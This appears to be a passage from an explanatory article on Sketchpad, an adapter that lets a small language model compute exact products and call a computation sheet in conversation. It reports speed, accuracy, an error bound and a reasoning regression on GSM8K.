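Multiplying 123,456 by 654,321 takes 96 views. Steps that don't depend on each other can share a forward pass, so 46 passes are enough. The formula gives a time of about 6.5 seconds. Two 100-digit numbers need 20,400 views, which would take more than 12 minutes no matter how many share a pass. An interpreter does either calculation in far less than a thousandth of a second.

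A conventional table with the same 1,553 entries could replace the network and give equally exact products. Mohsenvand's own software tests use such tables. An ordinary program is simpler when the rule is used on its own, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge about their networks. Sketchpad is therefore mainly useful where the network itself has to do the arithmetic, or as an example of how to prove that a trained network follows a procedure.

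### Sketchpad in conversation

People usually ask for a product in a sentence, so Mohsenvand trained a second adapter that can hold a conversation and use the sheet. When a reply needs an exact calculation, the model writes a short program for the sheet and pauses. The runtime carries out the program and puts the results into the reply. This works like a tool call, except that the same network and adapter also compute the digits. The second adapter also passed all 2,446 views.

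On 780 test items with new phrasings, 99.4% of the model's calls to the sheet were appropriate, and it made 98.9% of the calls it should have made. The original model, prompted with four examples, made 80.9% of them. The new adapter wrote the correct calculation for 98.3% of questions that contained a ready-made expression, 96.7% of equations, and 92.8% of word problems.

For about 7% of word problems, then, the sheet computes an exact answer to the wrong question. Mohsenvand's fourth theorem separates the ways an answer can go wrong:

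P(wrong answer) ≤ P(wrong procedure) + P(wrong input) + P(wrong use of the results)

The certificate covers only the first term, and only if the runtime is correct. For this model's word problems, the second term is much larger than any arithmetic error rate that would worry a user.

Training also made the model worse at reasoning. Mohsenvand had set a maximum loss of 2 points on each of three general benchmarks. On GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems, the adapter seemed to meet this limit, losing 1.6 points on 250 problems. But it was the fifth version he had scored on those problems, so its result may have been partly luck. He then tested it on the 1,069 problems he had not yet used. Its accuracy was 49.1%, compared with 54.9% for the original model, a loss of 5.8 points with a standard error of 1.7.

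| GSM8K problems | Number | Original model | Dialogue adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter called the sheet | 619 | 368 | 327 |
| Adapter answered without it | 450 | 219 | 198 |

The adapter did worse on both groups, so the sheet alone can't explain the loss. Mohsenvand attributes it to weaker reasoning over several steps, which could lead the model to multiply the wrong numbers even when the multiplier is correct.

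The software can switch the adapter off by multiplying its contribution to each layer by zero, which makes the model's outputs bit-for-bit identical to those of the original Qwen3.5-0.8B. Mohsenvand tried leaving the adapter off for the prose and switching it on only to write the program for the sheet. The original model then determines when to calculate, and it misses about a fifth of the calls it should make. Its prompt also has to include instructions for using the sheet, and these lowered its GSM8K accuracy by 34 to 37 points.
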